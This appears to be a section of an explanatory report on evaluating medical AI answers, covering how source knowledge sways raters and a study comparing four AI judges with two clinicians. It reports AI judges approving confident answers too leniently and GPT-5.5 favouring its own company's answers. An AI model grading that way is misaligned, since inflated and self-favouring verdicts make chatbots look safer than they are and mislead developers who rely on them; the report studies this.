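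Beliefs about who wrote an answer affect how both doctors and lay people rate it. Physicians who didn't know the source of the GPT-3 answers rated them about as highly as the doctors' replies, while physicians who did know rated them lower. The two groups were mostly different people, so knowing the source may not explain the whole difference. In the empathy study, readers gave their highest ratings to chatbot replies they believed a physician had written. Hiding the source is an easy precaution with any kind of rater.

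### AI models as judges

Paying doctors to read every answer is expensive, so developers often have AI models grade the answers instead. HealthBench's grader agrees with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another, but its errors could still be mostly too lenient or mostly too harsh.

In July 2026, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested how four AI models respond to incomplete medical questions. The study cut the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and had each model answer what was left. Answers counted as good if they acknowledged the gap, expressed uncertainty or asked a question, and as bad if they gave confident advice as if nothing were missing. The same four models then judged all 200 answers. Two independent clinicians also judged a sample of 50, without knowing which model had written each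 answer or how the AI judges had rated it.

The stricter clinician approved 52% of the 50 answers, and the more lenient one approved 70%. The four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than both. Replacing the stricter clinician with any of these judges would therefore make a chatbot look safer. The study doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, though, because the clinicians disagreed with each other on 13 of the answers.

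Clinicians sometimes rejected answers that all four judges had approved. Of the 31 such answers, the stricter clinician rejected 8, or about a quarter, and the more lenient clinician rejected about one in six. The judges may share a tendency to accept confident answers.

Requiring more judges to approve an answer did reduce the number of bad answers that got through, by the stricter clinician's standard:

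| Judges who must approve | Approved, but the clinician objected | Rejected, but the clinician approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two of four | 16 | 1 |
| Three of four | 12 | 3 |
| All four | 8 | 3 |

If all four judges must approve an answer, one objection is enough to flag it, so this is another case where a low quorum catches more problems. Even this rule approved a third of the 24 answers that the stricter clinician objected to. By the more lenient clinician's standard, it gave 14 wrong verdicts, compared with 12 when two approvals were enough. A developer would have to decide how cautious a chatbot should be before choosing a rule.

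Judges may also favour their own company's models. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges approved an average of 70% of them. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model. Afrasyab estimated that about 11 percentage points remained after accounting for this. That remainder could be chance for GPT-5.5 alone, but the pattern across all four models was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models at handling missing information when it was the only judge, and third when the whole panel judged.

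The sample was small, with 50 answers from 33 shortened conversations, and many of the cuts were crude. Fourteen of the conversations could still be answered as they stood, and 7 were about rewriting or administration. The gap between judges and clinicians was wider on the answers where important medical information really was missing, so the crude cuts probably don't explain the leniency. However, Afrasyab, a physician, decided which cuts were valid and was also a third rater in the clinicians' majority verdict used for that comparison.

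A developer who sends only disputed answers to a doctor would miss the 8 answers that all four judges approved but the stricter clinician rejected. To find such errors, doctors need to read a random sample of the answers that every judge approved.
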